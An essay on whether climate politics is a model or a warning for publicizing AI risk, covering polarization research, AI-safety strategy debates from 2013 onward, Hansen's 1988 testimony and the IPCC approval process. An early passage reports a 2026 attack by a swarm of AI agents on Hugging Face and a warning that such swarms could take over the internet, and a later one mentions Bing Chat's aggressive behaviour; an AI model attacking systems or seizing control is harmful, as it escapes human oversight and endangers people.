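# Climate Politics as a Model and a Warning for Publicizing AI Risk

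## The climate comparison and the question it is meant to answer

People who think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe have argued for years about whom to tell. They can go public, trying to change policy by persuading voters, the press and mass audiences, or they can work quietly through researchers, companies, donors and officials, at least until the case is harder to dismiss. Climate change is a standard comparison in this argument. Climate scientists warned of a danger decades away, and much of the world came to take it seriously. In the United States, though, belief in the danger split along party lines, so advocates of either approach can cite the same history.

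For most of its existence, the AI safety movement chose to work quietly. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes people who took jobs on safety teams at AI companies, in government and in think tanks. It credits this "inside game" with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which evaluates new models, and the testing and transparency requirements in the European Union's 2024 AI Act. But the Trump administration rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. Meanwhile, some campaigners had begun protesting, and a few went on hunger strike against the AI companies.

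*Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, gives the case for quiet work. A narrow audience makes it easier to keep the issue out of party politics, and if voters divide into pro-safety and anti-safety camps, cooperating with the anti-safety party gets harder. Most people attend to what affects their daily lives, so they may not care about AI risk until AI has done severe and visible harm, which could be too late. Lobbying officials is also faster than changing national opinion, which matters if dangerous systems are only a few years away. The essay's examples of well-handled risks are biological weapons and asteroid impacts, which officials manage without public demand. It also notes the objection that people have been lobbying officials for some time and haven't achieved enough. Biden's order lends this objection some support, because it owed a good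 deal to quiet work and the next president still revoked it.

### AI risk and why its remedies need governments

AI risk is the risk that advanced AI escapes human control or otherwise causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Developers now build agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and nobody can yet guarantee that a system more capable than its makers would do what they want. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote two months later that within six to twelve months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet.

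A company can respond to this by slowing down, but if it does so alone, its competitors pull ahead and the danger remains. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei that a slower pace would be worthwhile despite its drawbacks, and added that the companies would need their government's help with international coordination. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from the spring of 2023, had already made the same point by comparing AI to climate change. Many parties contribute to the problem, as many parties emit greenhouse gases, and getting all of them to stop requires government action, including international agreements. It also requires regulatory agencies with large, skilled staffs, which take time to build.

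The proposed remedies include rules on the computing power that developers use, export controls on hardware, legal liability for AI companies, and treaties between rival states. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, another LessWrong essay, points out that asking for these things is political, even when it is done quietly. The strategists disagree about whether voters need to be involved, and when.

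### American climate politics in outline

Scientists began to recognize warming as a potentially serious problem as far back as the 1950s, and the first World Climate Conference met in 1979. Protecting the environment was popular and, for a time, had support in both American parties. In *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts writes that climate scientists and environmentalists in the 1980s and early 1990s sought allies among Democratic politicians and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. Several flawed attempts at legislation followed in the 1990s, and fossil fuel companies took the opportunity to ally with Republicans. These companies and others with much to lose also funded a counter-campaign of organized messaging to prevent regulation. In Gallup polls cited by the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research center, the gap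 between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried a great deal about climate change grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 points in 2017.

### Politicization, polarization and related terms

People arguing about whether AI will "go the way of climate" often conflate several different things. *Politicization* happens when an issue becomes openly contested in politics, whether or not the dispute follows party lines. *Partisan polarization* is a wide and growing gap between the parties' politicians or voters on the issue. A fight between a governor and a legislature of the same party over an AI bill would politicize AI without polarizing the parties over it.

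Data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, are a real example of a politicized issue. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that they feature prominently in major races before the 2026 midterm elections. Yet about 60 percent of voters support limits on new data centers regardless of party, according to an Associated Press poll that the progressive news site Common Dreams summarizes in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

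Researchers can measure politicization and polarization separately. In *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage*, Hart, Chinn and Soroka (2020) studied 6,985 American news stories from the first months of the pandemic. They measured politicization by how often the stories mentioned politicians, and polarization by how much the words around mentions of Democrats differed from those around mentions of Republicans. Newspaper coverage scored high on both, while television network news was less politicized but about as polarized. The same researchers had earlier applied this approach to climate coverage in *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017*, and found that both had risen over three decades. Politicians came to fill climate stories gradually, but they filled COVID-19 stories almost at once. Counting politicians is a crude measure, and a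 high score isn't necessarily bad, since coverage of leaders from both parties uniting against a threat would also score high.

Strategists writing about AI sometimes confuse politicization with polarization. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, a post for the effective altruism movement, which supplies many of the people in AI safety, urges readers to keep AI safety from becoming politicized. But the disaster it describes is polarization, in which one party comes to oppose all safety measures. The confusion matters because someone trying to avoid politicization will want to say little in public, while someone trying to avoid polarization might say a great deal, provided that both Republicans and Democrats are saying it.

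*Partisan coding* is the public's habit of treating a position as belonging to one party. "Left-coded", for example, describes a view that sounds like one a person on the left would hold, whatever its merits. A voter may agree with a proposal and still feel that it belongs to the other party. An *elite cue* is a signal from a politician or other prominent figure that tells followers what people like them think. Hart and his co-authors draw on earlier research to explain why these cues matter for scientific warnings: when coverage is polarized, people tend to form opinions in line with the political leaders they trust and to reject conflicting information, even from experts.

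*Salience*, finally, is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. Polls make it easy to overestimate. In an autumn 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, about 8 in 10 American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers, and most also gave high importance to economic growth and the environment. Respondents can call everything on such a list important, so their answers do not show which item would change their vote.

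### Climate as a model and as a warning

As a model, climate politics shows how scientists can put a distant danger on the world's agenda. In a 2023 passage that Transformer quotes, the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel argued that activism was the right move in 1970, even though nobody had a foolproof plan, and that AI safety advocates should look to climate activists and their methods of "panic, lobbying, and outrage". *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* uses the same history to recommend almost the opposite approach, with patience, hopeful messages and organizations that build relationships with officials over many years. People who use the model thus disagree about how to campaign, but they share the belief that public concern, once it exists, gives officials a reason to act. Dahlgren adds in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that both problems may now suffer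 more from a lack of political will than from a lack of technical fixes. If that is right, the experience of a movement that had to build political will becomes more useful.

The climate model also counters one argument for quiet work, that people only care about what touches their daily lives. If that were true, climate activism should have failed, because for decades most of the harm lay in the future. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* concedes this and softens its position. It is less certain that the lesson applies to extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that prominent warnings about AI since the release of ChatGPT had increased public interest in regulating it, and suggested that talk of human extinction may be a poor way to mobilize people. That judgment predates the incidents and polls of 2026, and it concerns only one kind of message.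 A public campaign could still work by focusing on nearer harms, as climate campaigners did when they made warming tangible by tying it to things like traffic pollution.

Climate politics serves as a warning because it shows how publicity can end in deadlock. The fear is roughly that publicity makes the issue more salient, and politicians and affected industries then take positions that their followers read as elite cues. The public would come to associate concern about the danger with one party, the other party's voters would turn against it, and legislation that needs votes from both sides would fail. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* stresses that a universal message gave climate campaigners little protection. It says "the polar bears didn't save them from polarization", even though the campaigners had appealed to the future of everyone's children.

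Some people see climate politics as both a model and a warning. Felix de Simone came from environmental policy to PauseAI US, where he is an organizer. The group campaigns publicly for a halt to the development of more advanced AI. He told Transformer that the climate movement had taught him not to trust industry to set the narrative, but also that climate's polarization was an outcome to avoid "at all costs". The two views are compatible only if a movement can publicize its cause without polarizing people, and the strong form of the warning is that it cannot.

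### What the warning depends on

For the warning to count as a reason to stay quiet, three things have to be true:

1. Publicity caused the party split over climate change.
2. The split blocked climate policy.
3. AI would follow the same path.

Each is a claim about events that evidence can support or undermine, and some could be true while others are false. For example, if a split does block policy and AI is heading for one, but publicity had little to do with causing the climate split, then the danger is real but staying silent would not protect against it.

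The claim that publicity made environmentalism partisan is more doubtful than it first looks. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* finds that the present American divide is unusual compared with other issues, other countries and the country's own past. People in other rich countries heard much the same warnings about the climate, so publicity alone can hardly explain a peculiarly American gap. Heninger blames the choice of allies. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* puts more weight on industry money, on remedies that happened to suit the left, and on activists who also took up every other progressive cause. A public campaign might do these things differently or prepare for them. However, *A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"* finds critical flaws in Heninger's report, and the reviewer would have recommended that an academic conference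 reject it. One way to test these explanations is to check whether the parties diverged when coverage grew, when the alliances formed, or when the industry campaign began. Another is to check whether countries with loud climate movements but no comparable industry campaign also split.

The same essay on second causes states, "A polarized issue is a stalled issue," and Heninger likewise concludes that partisanship made environmentalism less effective without making it more popular. But the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 committed hundreds of billions of dollars or more to clean energy when the parties were already far apart. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* credits the law's scale to decades spent raising the issue's prominence. Partisan division therefore did not block all climate action, though it may have delayed or narrowed it.

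*Preventing AI Safety Politicization* gives a different account of how party conflict affects policy, borrowed from the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones. While a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups controls an issue, policy changes in small steps. Once the issue becomes a matter of partisan debate, policy can change suddenly and drastically. The post uses gun control as an example. After the National Rifle Association turned in 1977 from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms, laws grew more extreme in both directions. Some places stopped requiring permits to carry a gun, while others adopted "red-flag" laws to remove guns from dangerous people. If AI policy behaved like this, the main worry would be reversal at every change of government, which could be as bad as deadlock because a single lapse in AI policy might be enough to cause disaster.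 The record of climate laws before and after the partisan split, including how long they lasted, should show which account fits.

Whether AI would polarize as climate did depends partly on how closely the two issues resemble each other. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* observes that demands to "regulate tech companies" already sound left-wing and demands to "beat China" right-wing. President Trump drew the parallel himself in September 2026, when he likened the "AI Hoax" to the "Global Warming Scam" in a post that the Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* (2026) quotes. garrison (2026), in the short LessWrong post *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, thinks the fear is misplaced. The post argues that when a position is popular and salient, a partisan who adopts it improves his own standing without harming the position. One of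 its examples is the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders's attack on Flock surveillance cameras, which right-wingers praised while saying they disliked him.

A few chosen examples do not establish a rule, and popularity alone cannot prevent a partisan split, since environmental protection was popular in both parties before they divided over it. The argument therefore depends on salience, meaning whether voters ever cared enough about climate to vote out politicians who opposed action, and whether they care that much about AI now. Researchers can answer the question about AI by asking both parties' voters the same survey questions year after year and having them rank AI against their other concerns.

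## What AI risk strategists first took from climate politics, 2013 to 2023

For most of the 2010s, people worried about AI risk used climate change to ask whether the people who run governments could cope with a danger of that size at all. The partisan split over climate became prominent in their writing only around 2020, and advice about how to address the public came later still. Of eight texts from 2013 to 2023 that compare AI risk with climate change, none makes climate the main reason for working quietly. In two LessWrong discussions, climate is the chief example of the polarization the writers hope to avoid, but neither concludes that strategists should keep silent. One study considers climate as a precedent and sets it aside. The other five use climate as an illustration, often in a single sentence, and base their advice on something else.

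### MIRI looks for a precedent

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit devoted to making smarter-than-human AI turn out well, wanted to know how policy-makers would handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do the jobs people do. It asked Jonah Sinick to look at how they had handled comparable problems in the past. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six features of AGI that a useful historical case should share:

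1. The threat may arrive at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world may have very little experience with it by then.
3. A good outcome may require solving a difficult problem of global coordination.
4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

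Climate change seems to fit the criteria on coordination and advance work about as well as any recent problem. MIRI set it aside because the expected damage from warming looked very small next to the expected damage from AGI, and most of it would fall on disadvantaged people in poor countries. Policy-makers therefore had much less to fear for themselves. If people respond differently when their own lives are at stake, a poor record on climate gives limited insight into how they would respond to AGI.

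MIRI supported the claim about scale with a median estimate that warming would cost the poorest people about 20 percent of GDP a year. It also cited the economist Indur Goklany, who expected warming to account for only 13 percent of deaths from hunger, malaria and extreme weather through 2085. Much worse warming was possible but unlikely. Few credentialed scientists seemed to think that warming by 2100, even at the 95th percentile, would do more than begin to make some regions uninhabitable.

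The argument about incentives is weaker than the one about scale, because officials respond to the danger they perceive. Sinick made this point himself when discussing the 2008 financial crisis. He reasoned that people who think AI risk is large may act because they expect to die otherwise, but people who think it is small may leave the problem to somebody else. An official who doubts AI risk then has much the same incentives as one who expects warming to hurt other people. So climate politics may be more informative than MIRI allowed, at least before officials are convinced, which is when a campaign would matter most.

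Sinick was interested in the financial crisis because it hurt powerful people too. Recessions are bad for most businesses and workers, yet senior officials ignored a warning about excessive borrowing, and some risks were no agency's responsibility. He called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would deal with AI risk successfully. The Cuban missile crisis also counted against that view, because leaders had strong personal reasons to avoid nuclear war and still seem to have made many poor decisions. Sinick had investigated both cases only briefly, and MIRI drew no confident conclusions from them. The study gives no advice on whether to warn the public.

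Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, was more willing to treat climate as evidence of how elites would handle AI. In a LessWrong post, *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, he listed it with the financial crisis and the Iraq War among the issues that elites had failed to handle wisely. In his follow-up, *Elites and AI*, he said his current answer to the question was "probably not."

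Muehlhauser explained his pessimism at greater length in 2014, in MIRI's *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence*. The essay opens with David Victor, a professor of international relations, who thought the actions needed to hold warming to two degrees were "so heroic that we're not going to see them on this planet". Muehlhauser borrowed the phrase for AGI. He argued that our civilization routinely fails at much easier things. Countries don't copy opt-out organ donation even when it clearly works elsewhere, and economists laughed when he asked how to get governments to adopt textbook economics. Controlling AGI looked harder to him because the problem is new, there may be only a few chances to get it right, and competing developers have reasons to put speed before safety. He compared these developers to hockey players who go without helmets to gain a slight edge, although nearly all would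 vote for a helmet rule in a secret ballot.

He concluded from this that people should start earlier, try harder and spend more on AGI than on problems that civilization handles well. Fewer than five researchers were then working full time on Friendly AI, the attempt to design AI that would be reliably good for people. His advice was about effort, and someone could follow it by lobbying privately or marching in the street.

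The two MIRI texts are hard to reconcile. If climate policy failed because the people in charge had little to lose, as the 2013 study supposed, then its failure is weak evidence about what they could do when frightened. Muehlhauser didn't resolve this, and he acknowledged leaving open what exactly made civilization inadequate. He also granted that humanity had so far avoided nuclear war, if only barely, and had dealt with ozone-damaging chemicals.

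Publicity did come up in the comments on the post about elites. One reader was hopeful because the public already knew the idea of a dangerous AI, whereas climate campaigners had struggled to convince people that a threat existed at all.

### Failures of public discussion

By 2020 some researchers were less sure that this familiarity helped. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote mainly about technical research, but they also described social conditions that could make human extinction through AI more likely. These included races between developers, the economic displacement of humans, and "discourse impairment", in which people and institutions can't assess and address the risk together because they have trouble communicating about it.

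Critch and Krueger described four ways this could happen. Too many unreasonable alarms could make people stop listening, as in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf". The subject could become tied to political ideologies. Researchers could come to see their findings as too dangerous to share, which would hamper collaboration. Finally, the subject could remind people of science fiction and seem less serious than it is. They thought this last problem had already arisen, because sensational media reports had deterred some academics from working on the risk.

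They used climate change as their example of the political problem, pointing out that beliefs about it correlate strongly with party affiliation. If beliefs about AI risk came to do the same, the quality of discussion could fall, a possibility Seth Baum had also raised in 2018. They called this "politicization", though they were describing something closer to partisan polarization. A correlation between belief and party doesn't by itself show that people are discussing a subject badly, because one party may have judged the evidence better.

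Critch and Krueger make a stronger point about scientists. They cite Brysse and colleagues, who argued in 2013 that climate scientists may systematically underreport their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. They also cite an argument from a 1992 paper that such pressures can even affect which problems scientists choose to study. If that is right, the public hears a milder warning than the evidence justifies and can't easily correct for it.

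Critch and Krueger give some reason to speak out, since on their account holding back for fear of how a warning will sound does damage, as false alarms do. They proposed no publicity strategy, but they wanted people to monitor whether AI researchers feel comfortable stating their honest views to one another and to the public, and whether public and expert opinion on the risk agree. If everyone in the field kept quiet for tactical reasons, it could easily do badly on both measures.

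### Two models of how parties divide

Critch and Krueger did not explain how a subject becomes attached to a party. A LessWrong thread from the same year, *Trying for Five Minutes on AI Strategy*, contains two explanations, with different implications for anyone planning a campaign. The thread is a very informal source. The original poster claimed to know "basically nothing" about the subject and had spent about three hours on it. But a commenter said it seemed to be the only post on the topic on either LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, which suggests that strategists had given the question little attention.

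The author wanted to keep AI safety from becoming polarized as climate change had. One way was to avoid lay audiences, who might hear a distorted version of the message anyway. But international coordination would probably require politicians, who attend to what voters care about, so someone might have to make voters care about AI safety. The author did not resolve this dilemma.

In the discussion that followed, the author proposed what could be called the rival-party model. In this model, the parties tend to take opposite positions, so if one starts talking about AI safety, the other opposes it, and voters follow their own side. The author's example was Andrew Yang, who had just dropped out of the race for the Democratic presidential nomination. If Yang had won the nomination, Donald Trump might have taken the opposite position on AI, and Trump's supporters might have become skeptical of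 the risk.

The commenter argued that unless AI improves very suddenly or turns out to be easy to make safe, safety researchers will need more time, so someone will have to stop or slow its development. That would hurt AI companies and others who benefit from AI, and they would use political means to prevent it. The commenter believed the same dynamics had politicized climate change, so polarization over AI seemed inevitable.

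The author found this mostly right but asked why an industry's resistance should divide voters by party rather than make everyone indifferent. One possible answer drew on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who links moral appeals to political leanings: climate activism appeals to caring, which attracts the left, while the oil companies' side suits a party friendly to big business. The author admitted that Haidt's theory makes it puzzling that environmentalism also appeals to purity. The commenter's simpler answer was that parties are coalitions. A threatened industry can join an existing party much more easily than it can build an alliance from scratch, and this pushes its opponents towards the other party.

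If the rival-party model is right, who speaks first matters a great deal. Campaigners should worry about a prominent early champion in one party, and look for sponsors in both parties before either claims the issue. Waiting quietly until those sponsors are ready makes some sense. If the threatened-industry model is right, a balanced set of sponsors helps less, because companies react to the prospect of regulation. They would fight a serious proposal to slow them down whether it came from a mass movement or from a few experts advising a Senate committee. Staying quiet would at best delay that fight, and campaigners would need to use the delay to gather allies and evidence.

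At the time, AI companies were not behaving like oil companies. The author noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had publicly embraced many of the concerns about AI risk. The commenter offered a less comforting interpretation, that the companies had co-opted the more optimistic people worried about AI risk and intimidated the pessimists into silence. In this view, the pessimists could not win an open conflict, so they were waiting and building a stronger public case. That is a real argument for quiet work, but it holds only while the pessimists are politically weak, and it does not draw on what happened to climate policy.

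Nobody in the thread checked either model against the history of the climate movement, though the author suggested doing so. Heninger's later account is consistent with both models, since environmentalists courted Democrats and fossil fuel companies then allied with Republicans.

### Alexander's friendly oil companies

*Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, discusses how close AI companies are to their critics. Alexander opens by asking readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental groups belonged to one community and went to the same parties, and that an activist might get bored and go into coal. This comparison gives Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* its name. Alexander thought AI safety was really like this. Two of the biggest safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers. People worried about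 AI risk had helped found the leading companies, and people won over by Anthropic's emphasis on safety had supplied most of its $580 million in funding.

He then considered whether the movement should turn against the companies, as environmentalists had. He meant social disapproval and pressure for regulation, and ruled out anything violent or illegal. His case against doing so rested on three premises:

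1. A campaign to shame AI companies would do most harm to those capable of shame, which were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.
2. If those companies slowed down, others that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would catch up, and American regulation wouldn't restrain China.
3. Whoever built superintelligent AI first would decide how much effort to spend on making it safe.

A campaign could therefore delay dangerous AI and still make the outcome worse. Alexander used made-up dates to ask whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He recognized that the answer depended on the length of the delay. If the choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might allow so much progress on safety that even a careless developer would use it.

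Open conflict would have other drawbacks. The companies might stop paying for good safety research and giving the researchers access to their latest models. AI researchers outside the companies, whom the movement hoped to recruit, might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a faction out to destroy their way of life. The movement might also lose the chance to agree with the companies on voluntary precautions or to help draft regulations they would accept. Alexander judged the case for turning on the companies to be "pretty slim".

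Alexander is arguing for one kind of quiet work, in which safety advocates cooperate with industry. He takes his opening image and the comparison with oilmen from climate politics, but he doesn't ask whether environmentalists gained or lost by fighting oil companies. His historical evidence comes instead from the European ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power. He thought both had effectively stopped an industry, so these examples favor confrontation. He was also open to regulation, and imagined a coalition of labor unions, civil libertarians, anti-technology conservatives and people concerned about algorithmic fairness.

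A reply, AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, argued that the friendliness had deeper causes than tactics. Many people on both sides of AI research believe that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AI is the best tool for building it, whereas oil companies and environmentalists share no such goal. If so, fighting the companies would mean breaking up a community, which would require personal sacrifices that environmentalists never had to make. Another AI Impacts essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, restated Alexander's objections before assessing them. It began with his main points, the danger of losing an arms race and the difficulty of coordinating to avoid one.

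### The debate after ChatGPT

The alliance looked less attractive soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the comments on *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, one reader pointed out that the companies leading the feared race all had roots in AI safety, and that ChatGPT had drawn in billions from people who would otherwise have ignored the field. A professor at Peking University had just told a Communist Party conference that China must commit fully to AI. Another reader thought effective altruists might have to give up their close ties to the industry. These comments weaken Alexander's case, because avoiding a race was the main benefit he expected from cooperation, but they don't show that hostility would have prevented one.

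ChatGPT also brought AI risk to a wider public. The LessWrong index *Public Reactions to AI* includes a March 2023 post that collected examples of AI risk in the media. In *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, Seth Herd, who had done academic research on cognitive biases, wrote that he was looking forward to the next public scare. Microsoft's Bing Chat had caused a furor by behaving aggressively, which seemed to have changed some skeptics' minds, and he wanted people in AI safety to be ready to talk to the public when something similar happened.

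Herd used climate as his example of how this could go wrong. He cited a 2013 article by Deborah Lynn Guber on party polarization and global warming, and observed that about half of the American public (roughly, the Republican half) had grown more skeptical of human-caused warming even as the evidence and expert opinion converged. He attributed this mainly to motivated reasoning. People benefit socially from sharing the beliefs of those around them, so arguments for those beliefs come to mind more easily and contrary evidence is unpleasant to think about. He thought beliefs about AI risk were still weak and did not yet follow group lines. He concluded that advocates should persuade people before their beliefs solidified, with honesty, humility and empathy.

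Herd therefore took the warning from climate as a reason to go public soon. His advice is mostly about manners. He says that an advocate who predicts doom with 99 percent certainty may have good reasons under certain assumptions, but busy listeners won't wait to hear them and will decide he is crazy. He adds that ridicule and condescension make things worse.

His explanation is incomplete, as he partly recognized when he called the reasons for the climate split unclear. Motivated reasoning can explain why people stick to their group's belief, but not how Republicans and Democrats came to have different beliefs. If politicians or companies supplied those beliefs, polite advocates could still lose. One commenter made roughly this point, noting that fossil fuel companies had deliberately spread confusion. The commenter was unsure whether to expect propaganda on the same scale from AI companies,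 which were rich and powerful but part of a less entrenched industry.

Other comments under *AI scares and changing public beliefs* drew different lessons. One reader had spent years following a blog that criticized reconstructions of past climates, and came away thinking that some climate scientists refused to admit errors because right-wing media would seize on them. This is one person's impression, but it complicates Critch and Krueger's picture. Fear of looking alarmist leads scientists to understate a danger, but fear of helping skeptics can also lead them to hide weaknesses in the case for it. The reader preferred honesty even if it hurt in opinion polls. Another commenter expected almost any media coverage to help, because people tend to believe what they hear often. Herd agreed that exposure would help but warned that dirty tricks could deepen the polarization he now thought was under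 way among intellectuals.

He also doubted that public fear could achieve much without expert support. If the public thought AGI was dangerous but most people in the field did not, he expected governments to follow the experts and adopt rules that looked reassuring but did little. On this view, a public campaign depends on persuading specialists, which is also much of what quiet work involves. Herd found specialists harder to convince than ordinary people.

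People debating AI in 2023 also used climate in other ways. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) addresses the division between researchers who focus on AI ethics and those who focus on AI safety. It uses climate and COVID-19 as examples of division undermining a collective response. According to notes on the article *Can Humanity Survive AI*, people worried about extinction used climate to answer critics who accused them of distracting attention from present harms. They asked whether anyone would make the same complaint about work on the long-term effects of warming.

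Some of the more cautious strategists used other comparisons or none. According to *Our current big stupid*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky thought in early 2023 that anyone hopeful about AI policy should first try to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. He thought the attempt would teach them how hard policy is. He later changed his approach and began giving podcast interviews.

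A commenter on *The Dial of Progress*, another LessWrong post from 2023, repeated the worry that mass movements are hard to aim, when AI probably needs very specific solutions, and that polarization could make sensible discussion even harder. But the commenter added that because AI is frightening in obvious ways, a mass movement to shut it down might arise whether or not strategists wanted one, and that it could be much stupider if the people who had studied the risk stayed out of it.

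## Scientists raising the alarm on climate and on AI

American climate scientists worked quietly before any of them went public. In 1979 the White House's science policy office asked the National Academy of Sciences how far to trust studies predicting that carbon dioxide would warm the planet. The Academy looked for unbiased people outside its climate board, and nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth's surface by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way.

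They compared the results of several computer models of the atmosphere, checked them against simpler models, and looked for anything that might cancel the warming, but ran no new experiments. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about four watts of heat per square meter, a figure they trusted to within 25 percent. Warmer air holds more moisture, which traps more heat. They found no opposing effect strong enough to make the warming negligible. They worried most that the ocean might absorb heat for decades and hide the problem until a serious change in climate was inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the climate board, drew the political conclusion in his foreword: "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

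The Charney report firmly predicted warming but gave a wide range for how much, with the top three times the bottom. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, still used that range in 2013 and narrowed it substantially only in 2021. The National Academies still celebrate the report under the title *Building the Foundation of Climate Science*. But it was written for officials and did not make warming a public issue.

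### Hansen's testimony

James Hansen did that nine years later. Hansen directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies and had supplied some of the unpublished model results that Charney's group used. In June 1988, during a drought and on a 98-degree day in Washington, he told a Senate committee that the greenhouse effect "has been detected, and it is changing our climate now". Discover's *Endless Summer* describes other scientists as still hedging.

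Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, was 99 percent confident that the recent warming of about 0.4°C was a real trend, because natural variation in the climate would produce that much warming only about 1 percent of the time. People usually misremember the 99 percent as his confidence that greenhouse gases were the cause, for which he claimed only "a high degree of confidence". His evidence for the cause was that the upper atmosphere was cooling as the ground warmed, as expected from greenhouse gases, and he said this pattern was just beginning to emerge.

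The press merged the two claims. The Associated Press reported that there was only a 1 percent chance Hansen was wrong to blame man-made gases. Craig (2008), in Columbia University's alumni magazine, described him as 99 percent certain that pollution was already causing droughts and heat waves, although he had told the senators that nobody could blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect. It is hard to see how he could have prevented this, because he had explained the statistics carefully, but news of the number and the hot day spread further than his explanation.

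According to Craig, Hansen's testimony made "greenhouse effect" a household term, several members of Congress sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide within weeks, and George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised international action. ThePrint's *There was a warning about climate change in 1988. It was right* recounts that some fellow climate scientists thought Hansen had claimed more certainty than the evidence allowed. *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018), a retrospective on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, concludes that he was right to say that scientists had detected the warming. It also finds that his model was somewhat too sensitive to carbon dioxide. The model assumed 4.2°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and about 3.6°C would probably have matched the later record better.

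The central estimate of future warming had hardly changed since the Charney report, but by 1988 there was also a measurable trend, weather that made people want to listen, and a senior scientist, James Hansen, who was willing to draw a conclusion from the trend in public. AI strategists who cite Hansen as proof that one brave expert can put a danger on the agenda should also consider that the weather helped him.

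### How the IPCC works

In the same year the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC. Its first chairman, Bert Bolin, had been one of Charney's nine. The IPCC does no research of its own. It assesses what other scientists have published, and governments take part at nearly every stage:

1. Governments decide to commission a report and approve an outline of its chapters.
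2. Governments and observer organizations nominate authors. The officers of the relevant working group choose from these lists, and can add other experts whose work they know.
3. The authors write a first draft, and any interested expert may comment on it.
4. They write a second draft and a short Summary for Policymakers. Experts and governments comment on both.
5. The authors revise again, and governments send written comments on the summary.
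6. Government delegates meet the authors, usually for a week, and approve the summary line by line. They then accept the full report as a whole, without editing it.

IPCC authors have to answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments across all rounds for its Sixth Assessment Report, completed in 2023. The authors also rate their confidence in each key finding on a standard scale, based on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees.

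*Governmental Approval*, by the political scientist Kari De Pryck, describes the last step, partly from her own observation of IPCC meetings. The chair puts a sentence on the screen. If a delegation objects, the authors on the podium defend the wording or offer another. If a few countries remain unhappy, they meet the authors at the back of the room in what participants call a huddle. If many do, the chair sends the sentence to a contact group, which may meet for days. One delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country lead the group. If that fails too, the countries can record their disagreement or agree to delete the sentence. Delegates can't normally force a change on the authors without exposing the IPCC to severe criticism, but the authors are under pressure to compromise.

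In return, governments accept the findings as their own. Rajendra Pachauri, a former IPCC chairman, told a UN summit in 2009 that all the world's governments had approved the latest report. A country that has agreed to a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it in treaty negotiations, and campaigners have begun to use the summaries as evidence in lawsuits. *The Politics of Approval* traces sentences from the summaries into ministers' speeches and press coverage. But accepting a finding does not commit a government to acting on it. In 2018 the Trump administration approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming but had the minutes record that it did not thereby endorse all the report's findings. The United States then joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at that year's climate conference.

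The IPCC process is slow, with five to seven years between major assessments, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008). It also favors statements that no one objects to. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Finland tried to have the summary of the latest synthesis report name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out. De Pryck gives other cases, including a fight over a graph of emissions by countries' income group, which several governments did not want in a summary while they were negotiating the Paris Agreement. A paragraph on climate justice survived only because its authors threatened to resign. Authors who expect such fights may soften a sentence before any delegate sees it.

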